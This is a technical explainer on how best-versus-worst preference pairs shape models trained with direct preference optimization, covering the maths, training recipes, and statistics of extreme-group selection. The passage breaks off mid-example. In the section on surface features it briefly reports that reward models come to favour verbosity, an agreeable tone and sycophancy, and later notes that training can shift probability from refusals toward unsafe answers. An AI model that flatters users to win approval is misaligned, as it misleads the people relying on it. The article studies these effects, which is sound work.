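# What best-versus-worst preference pairs teach a language model

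## How a best-versus-worst preference pair is built

Preference training is one of the last stages of making a chat assistant. A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text, then fine-tunes it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Preference training then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled, to make responses like the better one more probable. People can supply the labels, but a popular and cheaper method is to sample several responses from the model itself, score each with a second model, and pair the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored one.

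The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For a prompt $x$, it assigns each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights. Language models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of a whole response is a sum with one term per token. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy from before preference training, usually the SFT model. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number meant to track quality. A general language model with a grading prompt can do the same job and is then usually called a judge. A preference pair consists of a chosen response $y_w$ (for "winner") and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "loser") to the same prompt.

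### From a preference to a loss

Most methods for learning from such pairs rest on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt have hidden rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, then

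$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

The older way to use this model, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two steps. The developer fits a reward model to the pairs, then trains the policy to earn a high reward while paying a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. A number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. They started from the known solution of the penalised problem. For any reward function $r$, the best policy is

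$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to the same prompt share it, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a probability of preference in terms of the policy and the reference model. Choosing the policy that makes the observed labels most likely then means minimising the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

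$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\hat r(y)$ is the implicit reward of a response, which is positive if training has made the response more probable than under the reference model and negative if less probable. The loss falls as the implicit reward of the chosen response rises above that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common value, a difference of 3 in implicit reward requires the two log-ratios to differ by 30. With $\beta = 0.5$, they need to differ by only 6, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

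### The order goes in, the score gap stays out

The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ contains prompts, chosen responses and rejected responses, but no scores. DPO therefore keeps only the sign of the difference between the reward model's scores, not its size. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEACON* that the sign gives the direction of a preference and the size gives the certainty.

*Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives an example with four candidates that score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. The first is clearly the best and the other three are nearly indistinguishable, yet DPO treats the pair 0.9 against 0.1 the same as the pair 0.07 against 0.05, because its loss doesn't include the judge's scores. At the first training step, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every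 pair contributes the same loss, $\log 2$. Later, each pair's weight depends on how wrongly the policy's own implicit rewards order the two responses.

The size of the quality gap between two responses can still affect training indirectly, through how often raters prefer each one. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that if a share $\eta$ of labels favours the first response, the loss on that pair is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by $\log(\eta/(1-\eta))$. This target is about 2.2 if nine out of ten raters prefer the first response, and about 0.4 if six out of ten do. Wrong labels shift the target, so if a fifth of the labels in the nine-out-of-ten case flip at random, it drops to about 1.0.

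Best-versus-worst data mostly rule this out too. Each pair normally appears once, and its single label follows mechanically from the scores. Taken alone, such a pair has no finite target, because the loss keeps falling as the two responses move apart. Only the end of training or the effect of other pairs limits the separation.

### Sampling, scoring and discarding

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe the best-versus-worst rule in *Finding the Sweet Spot* and call it "conventional practice". For each prompt, the policy generates $N$ responses and the reward model scores them all. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one, and the rest are unused. With five responses, the rule keeps one of ten possible pairs and leaves three responses out of the training set.

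Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe an open recipe in *LLM-jp-4*. They built two Japanese language models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, and made a separate set of pairs for each from that model's own responses, sampling four per prompt from the SFT model. The judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, using a grading prompt that listed usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. For a set of safety-related prompts, the judge used a different grading prompt and a scale from 1 to 5.

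The team used the highest-scored response as the chosen one and the lowest-scored as the rejected one. Whole-number scores on four responses can easily tie. When they did, the team picked one chosen response at random from those tied for the highest score and up to two rejected responses from those tied for the lowest, so some prompts produced two pairs. The team kept a helpfulness pair only if the top score was above 6 and the score gap was at least 2, and a safety pair only if the top score was above 3 and the gap was at least 1. To limit length bias, it also dropped every pair in which one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other.

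That left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger. The safety prompts supplied 1,193 and 1,327 of them, less than 1% in both cases.

This recipe uses the score gap only to filter pairs. The DPO loss then treats a pair that scored 7 and 5 the same as a pair that scored 10 and 1. The grade and the training signal also differ in which text they cover. Both models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer, and the judge was instructed to grade primarily the final answer, but the loss sums log-probabilities over the entire response. Training therefore also changes the probability of reasoning text that counted little toward the grade.

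Four samples is slightly below the usual number. *SimPO* (2024), whose setup many later studies copied, used five responses per prompt, sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and scored by a small ranking model called PairRM. The responses came from the model itself to reduce the mismatch between the training data and what the model would produce on its own. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, also describe pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one as the usual choice, and cite earlier work in which five samples were enough for significant gains.

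Developers also apply the rule at industrial scale. For the models in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), the developers sampled five responses for each of about a million conversations, added the one or two responses already in the source datasets, and had a jury of language models score them all. They kept about 700,000 conversations. Smaller research projects apply the rule too. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), the researchers trained models to write reports, sampled five reports per prompt, and kept the best and worst only if the best scored at least 4 and the worst at most 3.

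### Why practitioners choose the extremes

The main reason to pair the best response with the worst is that fewer pairs are mislabeled. A judge's errors are most likely to reverse the order of two responses when their scores are close. Suppose a judge's score is a response's true quality plus a random error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. If two responses are picked at random, the one with the higher score is truly better 75% of the time. If the same judge scores five responses, the top-scored one is truly better than the bottom-scored one about 90% of the time, because their scores are usually further apart.

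DPO also converges faster on pairs with a large reward margin, according to a bound on its convergence rate derived in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025). The bound does not show what the model has learned by the time it converges.

Training on only the best-versus-worst pair also saves compute, since using all ten pairs from five responses takes ten times as many pair computations. A single pair per prompt also gives each prompt the same weight in the average. These advantages hold at four or five samples, but Xiao, Ye and colleagues found that the best-versus-worst rule stops helping, and often hurts, as the number of samples $N$ grows towards 200.

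Not everyone uses the lowest-scored response as the rejected one. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained an influential early DPO chat model on UltraFeedback, a collection of 64,000 prompts with four responses each, written by a variety of models and scored by GPT-4. They took the response with the highest mean score as chosen, but drew the rejected response at random from the other three "to encourage diversity and make the DPO objective more challenging". Barring ties, the rejected response is the worst of the four a third of the time. Otherwise it is the second- or third-best, which a best-versus-worst set would have left out.

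*Region-Normalized DPO for Medical Image Segmentation under Noisy Judges* (2026) uses a similar compromise. By default, it pairs the top candidate with a random lower-ranked one, because random negatives cover a broader range of pairs and make the method less sensitive to occasional errors in picking the top candidate.

Zephyr's pairs are still used, as a dataset called UltraFeedback Binarized with 61,100 training examples. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) is one recent paper that uses it. A study that trains on this dataset unchanged is using best-versus-random pairs. A study that takes only the prompts and samples new responses, as in the second of the two setups in *SimPO*, normally uses best-versus-worst pairs. If the two studies disagree, either the pairing rule or the source of the responses could be the cause.

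### Measuring the result

Studies of pairing rules often test their models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the length-controlled win rate, which uses a logistic regression to predict the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length between the two answers, and the instruction's difficulty. Setting the length term to zero estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The correction is large enough to change conclusions. When Dubois and colleagues asked one GPT-4 model for detailed instead of concise answers, its raw win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

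A judge that rewards length when it evaluates a finished model may do the same when it scores training candidates. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored responses selects for everything that affects the score, including the judge's errors and biases. In the calculation above, half of the average score gap between the top and bottom response is judge error. Random error like this tends to average out over many thousands of pairs, but a consistent bias doesn't, because it favours the same sort of response every time.

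For a prompt that asks how to remove limescale from a kettle, the best of five responses might recommend the right acid while the worst recommends bleach. The best response might also be twice as long, use numbered steps and open with a friendlier sentence. DPO raises the probability of the best response relative to the worst, but nothing in the pair marks the acid as the part that mattered, so it is unclear which of these differences the model learns.

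## What DPO learns from a set of pairs

The simplest case to analyse is an ideal policy that can set the probability of every response separately and trains on unlimited data until its loss stops falling. Pan, Cai and colleagues work out where such a policy ends up in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025). For a given prompt, let $\pi_w(y)$ be the probability that response $y$ turns up as the chosen member of a pair, and $\pi_l(y)$ the probability that it turns up as the rejected one. If the two members of each pair are independent draws, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

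$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In effect, DPO multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The factor is the ratio of how often the response is chosen to how often it is rejected, with that ratio raised to the power $1/\beta$. A response chosen as often as it is rejected gets a factor of 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response chosen twice as often as it is rejected gets a factor of $2^{10}$, or about a thousand.

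The formula follows from the log-odds target of the previous section. Take two responses $a$ and $b$. With independent draws, $a$ appears as chosen and $b$ as rejected with probability $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and the reverse happens with probability $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The loss on this pair is lowest when the difference in implicit reward equals the log of the ratio of those two probabilities. That log splits into a term for $a$ minus the same term for $b$, so a single reward function can meet the target for every pair at once:

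$$\hat r(y) = \log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)} + \text{constant}$$

The argument holds even if the labels neither follow the Bradley-Terry model nor reflect quality. Anything that makes a response more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones counts as reward.

### The reward from best and worst of N

For best-versus-worst pairs, both probabilities have a simple form. Let $F$ be the share of the policy's responses that score lower than $y$, so that $F = 0.9$ for a response at the 90th percentile. A response is the best of $N$ if the other $N-1$ all score lower, which happens with probability $F^{N-1}$. It is the worst if they all score higher, which happens with probability $(1-F)^{N-1}$. The other factors are the same in both cases and cancel, which leaves

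$$\hat r(y) = (N-1)\,\log\frac{F}{1-F} + \text{constant}$$

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) derives the exact version for a finite set of responses without tied scores and proves that the resulting reward always ranks responses in the same order as the scorer.

At the 90th percentile, $F/(1-F)$ is 9 and its logarithm is about 2.2. With five samples, the implicit reward is about 8.8 above that of the median response. With 200 samples, it is about 437 above. The table gives more values, including some for when the rejected response is drawn at random from the policy and the formula becomes $(N-1)\log F$.

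| Percentile of the response | Best vs worst, N = 5 | Best vs random, N = 5 | Best vs worst, N = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −18.4 | −15.6 | −914 |
| 10th | −8.8 | −6.4 | −437 |
| 50th | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90th | 8.8 | 2.4 | 437 |
| 99th | 18.4 | 2.7 | 914 |

The two rules for picking the rejected response lead to the most different rewards among the best responses. When the rejected response is picked at random, the reward at the 99th percentile is only 0.4 higher than at the 90th, because good responses are still sometimes rejected. Under the best-versus-worst rule, the difference is 9.6, because a good response is almost never the worst of five.

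This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of rejected responses often matters little. But their argument covers rejected distributions that differ only where chosen responses are rare, while random and worst-of-five responses differ where chosen responses are common. However, they also cite earlier experiments by Khaki and colleagues in which the two rules performed about equally well, probably because real training stops long before it reaches the rewards in the table.

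Those rewards are extreme because, with $\beta = 0.1$, a difference of 9.6 in implicit reward means that training multiplies the odds of the 99th-percentile response over the 90th-percentile one by $e^{96}$. A policy that reached this optimum would give almost all its probability to the single highest-scoring response to each prompt.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) uses the same kind of data to train toward a much milder target, a model that writes in one attempt what best-of-$n$ sampling would have picked from $n$ attempts. Such a model beats the reference model with probability $n/(n+1)$, or 83% for $n = 5$. Its divergence from the reference model, measured as the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for its own responses, is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 0.8 for $n = 5$. Gui and colleagues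 prove that this win rate is very close to the highest possible at that divergence.

One method trains on best-of-$n$ and worst-of-$n$ samples with a loss based on the formula for the best-of-$n$ distribution. Under that formula, the log-ratio of the best sample should exceed that of the worst by $(n-1)(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1})$ on average, which is 8.3 for $n = 5$. At the DPO optimum for independently drawn best and worst responses, with $\beta = 0.1$, the gap is 167, twenty times as large. How far the policy moves therefore depends on the loss, because the pairs determine only the order of the responses.

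Both targets depend only on a response's percentile, so the size of the score gap drops out here too.

### Pairs from the same pool never reverse

The derivation assumed that the best and worst responses are drawn independently, but in practice both come from the same pool of $N$. If the best came from one pool of five and the worst from another, the worst would outscore the best in one pair out of 252 on average. These rare reversals keep the target finite, but they cannot happen within a single pool, where the best response always scores at least as high as the worst.

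Pukdee and colleagues show that without reversals, an unrestricted reward function has no finite optimum on the whole dataset, just as it has none on a single best-versus-worst pair. The formula still predicts the order of the responses well. They prove that if the rewards stay within a fixed bound, the solution for same-pool pairs approaches the solution for independent pairs as $N$ grows. The error shrinks geometrically for best-versus-worst pairs, but only in proportion to $1/(N-1)$ for best-versus-random pairs.

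Choosing the two responses in a pair independently would make little practical difference to the size of the rewards. Even with separate pools of five, a 10th-percentile response would be chosen over a 90th-percentile one only once for every 43 million times the reverse happened. The LLM-jp-4 recipe produced about 150,000 pairs per model, so such a pair would be unlikely to appear. In either case, the learning rate, the number of training steps and $\beta$ determine the final policy.

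Most of the responses in the table would also be missing from the data. The chance that the best of 200 samples falls at or below the 90th percentile is less than one in a billion, so the response with a reward of 437 would practically never appear in a pair. Pan and colleagues prove that the ideal policy gets no signal about responses that its pairs leave out. A real dataset contains only a handful of responses to each prompt, so almost everything the model writes after training will be new. A language model still learns something about these new responses, because the same weights produce every response.

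### Two ways in for surface features

The ideal policy learns only the scorer's ranking, so it favours long answers or bold headings only if the scorer ranked them higher, as scorers often do. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2025) lists verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy among the features that reward models pick up because they correlate with human preference labels.

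Choosing the extremes makes such a bias more visible in the data. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measure how well a feature gives away the label by the accuracy of a classifier that sees only that feature and guesses when both responses have it or both lack it. The accuracy is

$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\lvert p_w - p_l \rvert$$

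where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the shares of chosen and rejected responses with the feature. Suppose that half of a policy's responses have headings, that headings do nothing for quality, and that they raise the judge's score by half a standard deviation. With normally distributed scores, headings alone identify the chosen response in about 57% of pairs when $N = 2$, 64% when $N = 5$ and 80% when $N = 200$. The judge is equally biased in all three cases.

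The other way in is through the shared weights, and it works even with a perfect scorer. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features. Some features are causal, meaning that they determine quality. The others are spurious and only correlate with it. For such a policy, DPO amounts to logistic regression on $\Delta\phi$, the difference between the features of the chosen and the rejected response. Early in training, when implicit rewards are small, the change $\tilde\theta$ in the feature weights settles where

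$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \quad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}]$$

A spurious feature generally ends up with some weight if it is more common among the chosen responses than the rejected ones, or if its differences within pairs correlate with those of a causal feature. In the first case, it starts gaining weight at the first training step.

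An invented example shows why this happens when every label is right. Suppose the chosen response is always higher in quality, by 2 points in half of the pairs and by 0.5 in the other half. Independently of quality, it is friendlier by 1 point in 80% of pairs and less friendly by 1 point in the other 20%. Solving the equations gives quality a weight of 0.51 and friendliness a weight of 0.22, both times $2/\beta$. Quality alone would order every pair correctly, but it only weakly separates the pairs with a small quality difference. In most of those pairs, friendliness increases the separation, which lowers the loss.

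More data of the same kind doesn't fix the problem, because the weights depend on averages over the whole distribution of pairs. Moya and colleagues split the error after deployment into a part that shrinks as the dataset grows and a part that doesn't, which comes from spurious correlations changing between training and use. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) summarize this work in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* and stress that the problem would remain with infinite data and no mislabeled pairs. The exact equations apply only to the simplified policy and to small implicit rewards, so the evidence for language models comes from experiments.

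### Evidence from language models

Curci and colleagues tested a way to make pairs without a judge, in which a larger model always writes the chosen response and a smaller model from the same family always writes the rejected one. They started from the preference dataset of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, in which a language model had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts and generated new responses with several fixed pairs of models. Training on the original dataset raised OLMo 2 1B's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 percentage points, while training on the fixed-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average.

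The fixed pairs were nevertheless easier to learn across the trained models. The share of training pairs in which the implicit reward ranked the chosen response above the rejected one was about 27% higher than with the original data, but the models did not get better at the tasks.

One explanation is that chosen and rejected responses differ in style. On grade-school maths problems, Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell them apart using formatting features such as bold text and hash marks, but not length. It ranked a randomly selected chosen response above a randomly selected rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of OLMo 2 models, whose responses hardly differed in length, and 100% of the time for another pair of models.

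The evidence that style caused the poor results is indirect, since Curci and colleagues did not remove the style differences and retrain. Part of the gap could also come from wrong labels, because a larger model's answer is sometimes the worse one. The researchers also drew responses from nine models, still without a judge, which should make any one model's habits less informative. Compared with fixed pairs, this improved the average score of three of the four models they trained. The gain for Gemma 2 2B rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. All four models still did much worse than with judge-ranked data.

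On-policy best-versus-worst pairs avoid the most severe form of this problem. The same model writes both responses, so its habits appear in both, and a surface feature can predict the label only if it correlates with the score.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, ran a more controlled test by planting the misleading features themselves. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with DPO on two tasks. In the first, the model recommends one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating largely determine the better choice, while seven other fields, such as the age of the building, only correlate with it. In the second, the safe response is always preferred and usually contains more of a certain emoji. The test data reversed both correlations.

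The researchers tested a remedy, which was to add ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the misleading feature, with each response labeled the winner half of the time. Any difference in implicit reward between two tied responses raises the loss, so ties push the weight of the feature towards zero. A tie has no effect if the two responses already have the same implicit reward, so the researchers compared random ties with the ties that had the largest differences. With 500 ties, selecting them this way instead of at random raised accuracy on the reversed test from 74.6% to 92.1% for hotels and from 59.3% to 68.4% for emojis.

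After training on 500 random ties, the models still relied on the planted features enough that a better choice of ties could add 9 to 17 points. In the emoji task, the model trained on the selected ties was still wrong on almost a third of the test pairs. How far this carries over to natural preference data, where nobody knows the full list of misleading features, is an open question. Best-versus-worst data contain few near-ties, especially when pairs must meet a minimum score gap, as in LLM-jp-4, so a developer would have to add ties.

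### An easy feature can use up the signal

The order in which the model learns features matters too, because the training signal from a pair fades. For a single pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\;\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, and the $\sigma$ factor sets the strength of the push. The factor starts at 0.5, when both implicit rewards are zero. Once the chosen response's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected one's, the factor is 0.047, less than a tenth of its starting value. At a difference of 5, it is 0.007. If the rejected response's implicit reward is 3 higher instead, the factor is 0.95.

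The factor doesn't depend on how the policy came to tell the two responses apart. Suppose every chosen response in a dataset opens with a friendly sentence and no rejected response does. The opening is easy to learn because it is always in the same place and uses similar words. Once the opening alone creates a difference of 3, the pull towards everything else that separates the pairs, including the right acid for the kettle, has fallen by 90%. In research on image and text classifiers, this is called gradient starvation, because the feature a model learns first leaves little gradient for learning the others.

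Pairs that contradict a shortcut limit how much the policy learns to rely on it. If one pair in five has the friendly opening on the rejected side, the policy gets those pairs wrong, and each one receives twenty times the gradient weight of a pair it gets right. Together they supply about five-sixths of the total weight, all of it against the shortcut. Training therefore partly corrects reliance on a feature that predicts the label most of the time, but not on one that predicts it every time.

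Extreme pairing reduces the number of exceptions. In the example with headings, only the rejected response has headings in about 13% of pairs when $N = 5$, but in about 4% when $N = 200$. A short training run may still end before the differences in implicit reward grow large enough for the number of exceptions to matter.

### When both responses lose probability

The DPO loss depends on the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, and that difference can grow while both rewards fall. Researchers call this likelihood displacement because the probability removed from these two responses has to go to other responses.

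Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, trace the problem to the rejected response. The loss approaches zero as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen one. They plot the loss for a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. With those starting values and $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the chosen response's probability to 0.8 and leaving the rejected one's unchanged lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.66. Halving the chosen response's probability to 0.2 and cutting the rejected one's to 0.001 lowers the loss to 0.52, which is a better result by DPO's measure. In the second case, the total probability of all other responses rises from 0.5 to about 0.8, although no pair contained any of them.

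Shared weights explain how a step meant to raise the chosen response can lower it. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After one small step on one pair,

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) \propto \lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l) \propto g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l \rVert^2$$

The chosen response's probability falls when $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$. This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is longer. The rejected response's probability then falls even further, so the difference between the two still grows and the loss still decreases. Two responses from the same model to the same prompt often share much of their wording, which makes similar gradients more likely.

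Whether displacement is harmful depends on where the probability goes. It may go to better answers than the chosen one, or to answers nobody has scored. In safety training, it can move from refusals towards the answers those refusals were meant to replace.

Cho and colleagues examine three repairs:

- Adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response pushes its probability up directly. With the common settings, though, this extra term pulls on the chosen response at least ten times as hard as DPO does, and its dominance grows as the DPO signal fades.
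- A penalty that applies only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability is gentler, but a large enough cut to the rejected response can still outweigh it.
- Their own method, Bounded DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and its reference probability, with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. The mixture can't reach zero, so there is a limit to what pushing the rejected response down can achieve. For a single pair whose loss falls at every step, they prove that the chosen response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ times its reference probability.

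All three protect the chosen response as a whole, including its headings and its friendly opening, so none of them does anything about shortcuts.

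## What statisticians found about comparing only the extremes

Psychologists have long compared only the top and bottom scorers in a group, and statisticians have worked out in detail how this affects a measured relationship. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) gives an early example from 1900, in which the psychologist Alfred Binet picked the 5 most intelligent and the 6 least intelligent children from a class of 32 and compared their results on a set of mental tests.

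In the extreme groups approach, a researcher measures a variable $x$ for many people, keeps only those with very high or very low values, and studies how $x$ relates to a second variable $y$ among them. In one study that Preacher and colleagues cite, researchers gave a large sample a questionnaire about anger while driving and kept the top and bottom quarters. Best-versus-worst pairs come from the same kind of selection, repeated for every prompt. Here responses replace people, the judge's score is $x$, and any other property of a response can be $y$. Length is a convenient $y$ because it is easy to measure and judges often favour it.

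### More power from the same number of cases

Researchers usually choose this design to increase statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real relationship. If a researcher can measure $y$ for only 100 people, the test has more power when those people come from the two ends of the $x$ distribution, because large differences in $x$ go with larger differences in $y$, which are easier to distinguish from noise.

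Preacher and colleagues show the size of the gain with a formula from Alf and Abrahams (1975). If the researcher takes a share $p$ of a normal distribution from each end, the quantity that determines the power of the test grows by the factor

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{z\,h}{p}}$$

where $z$ is the cutoff in standard deviations and $h$ is the height of the normal curve at that point. For the top and bottom quarters, the factor is 1.36. The same quantity also grows with the square root of the sample size, so 100 people from the outer quarters give about as much power as 186 people from the whole range.

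A more extreme selection always gives more statistical power if the number of people measured stays the same. But when people are selected from a fixed pool, a more extreme selection leaves fewer of them to measure, so there is a best compromise. Several statisticians calculated that a comparison of two group means has the most power when each group contains about 27% of the pool, which psychologists call the twenty-seven per cent rule. Fowler (1992), in *Using the extreme groups strategy when measures are not normally distributed*, found in simulations that about the same share works best for most non-normal distributions, but not for a uniform one.

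The best and worst of four responses are the top and bottom 25%, and the best and worst of five are the top and bottom 20%. So the usual sample sizes in preference training happen to be close to the rule, but the best and worst of 200 are the top and bottom 0.5%.

The power benefit disappears if the researcher measures $y$ for everyone and then throws away the middle cases. Preacher and colleagues call this post hoc subgrouping and advise strongly against it. Alf and Abrahams had proved that removing cases cannot raise the power of the test if the error variance is the same across the range of $x$. Preacher (2015) later wrote in *Extreme Groups Designs* that subgrouping has the disadvantages of the extreme groups approach without its advantages.

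Whether the same criticism applies to best-versus-worst pairs depends on which step is the most expensive. Fowler describes the extreme groups approach as a strategy for when $x$ is cheap to measure and $y$ is expensive. That strategy fits well if a reward model picks two of five responses and a person compares them, because the person's time is the expensive part. But in the standard recipe, the developer has already generated and scored all five responses, so dropping three of them saves only training computation.

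When scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of five responses to a prompt provide 77% of the information that all five provide about the slope of length on score, while two picked at random provide 25%. The precision of the estimated slope is proportional to the sum of the squared deviations of the scores from their mean. In units of the score variance, this sum averages 4 for all five responses, 3.08 for the best and worst, and 1 for a random pair.

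With five sampled responses, a best-versus-worst pair is about three times as informative as a random pair, and keeping the other three responses would add less than a third more information. With 200, the best and worst contain only about 8% of the information in the full set.

### A larger correlation from the same slope

Selecting people by $x$ does not bias the regression slope. If each extra point of $x$ goes with an average of 0.4 extra points of $y$ across the whole range, the same is true at the two ends. But keeping only the extremes does raise the correlation, because it increases the variation in $x$ and therefore the share of the variation in $y$ that goes with $x$. If the true correlation is 0.4, keeping only the top and bottom quarters raises it to about 0.51.

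Comparing only the extremes inflates correlations near 0.5 the most, and the inflation disappears near 0 and 1. *A latent variable model approach to estimating systematic bias* (Hauner, Zinbarg and Revelle, 2013) puts the inflation at up to 0.13 for the usual splits into thirds or quarters, based on simulations by Preacher and colleagues. Feldt, who published one of the first serious analyses of this design in 1961, warned that it could lead experimenters "to exaggerate the importance of trivial results".

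Some researchers increase their effect sizes this way on purpose. In *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) drew samples with different age distributions from about 29,000 people with brain scans in the UK Biobank, a large health study. The standardized effect of age on grey matter volume was 60% larger in samples with many people at both ends of the age range and few in the middle than in samples with a bell-shaped age distribution. To reach 80% replicability, the researchers needed fewer than 100 people instead of about 200.

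Brains aged the same way in both kinds of sample. The larger standardized effect helps researchers detect a relationship and its direction, but it misleads them about how strong the relationship is in the population. Preacher and colleagues therefore consider extreme groups best suited to pilot studies and other exploratory work.

### A worked example with quality and length

For preference pairs, an invented example shows what the same selection does to a judge's liking for length. Suppose that a judge's score correlates 0.6 with the true quality of a response and 0.4 with its length, and that all three variables are jointly normal. If $S$, $Q$ and $L$ are the score, the quality and the length, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

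$$Q = 0.6\,S + e_Q, \qquad L = 0.4\,S + e_L$$

The remainders $e_Q$ and $e_L$ are independent of the score. Their variances are $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$ and $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$, because the total variance has to be 1.

Let $R$ be the score gap between the best and the worst of $N$ responses. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, lists the average of $R$ as 1.128 for $N = 2$ and 2.326 for $N = 5$, and his approximation for larger samples gives about 5.5 for $N = 200$. The average difference in quality is $0.6R$ and the average difference in length is $0.4R$, so their ratio is 1.5 at every $N$.

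The share of pairs in which the longer response is the chosen one also depends on the remainders. The difference between two independent remainders $e_L$ has a variance of $2 \times 0.84 = 1.68$, or a standard deviation of 1.30. For a given score gap, the chosen response is longer with probability

$$P(\Delta L > 0 \mid R) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.4\,R}{1.30}\right) = \Phi(0.31\,R)$$

where $\Delta L$ is the length of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $t$. For quality, the variance is $2 \times 0.64 = 1.28$, and the factor 0.31 becomes $0.6/\sqrt{1.28} = 0.53$.

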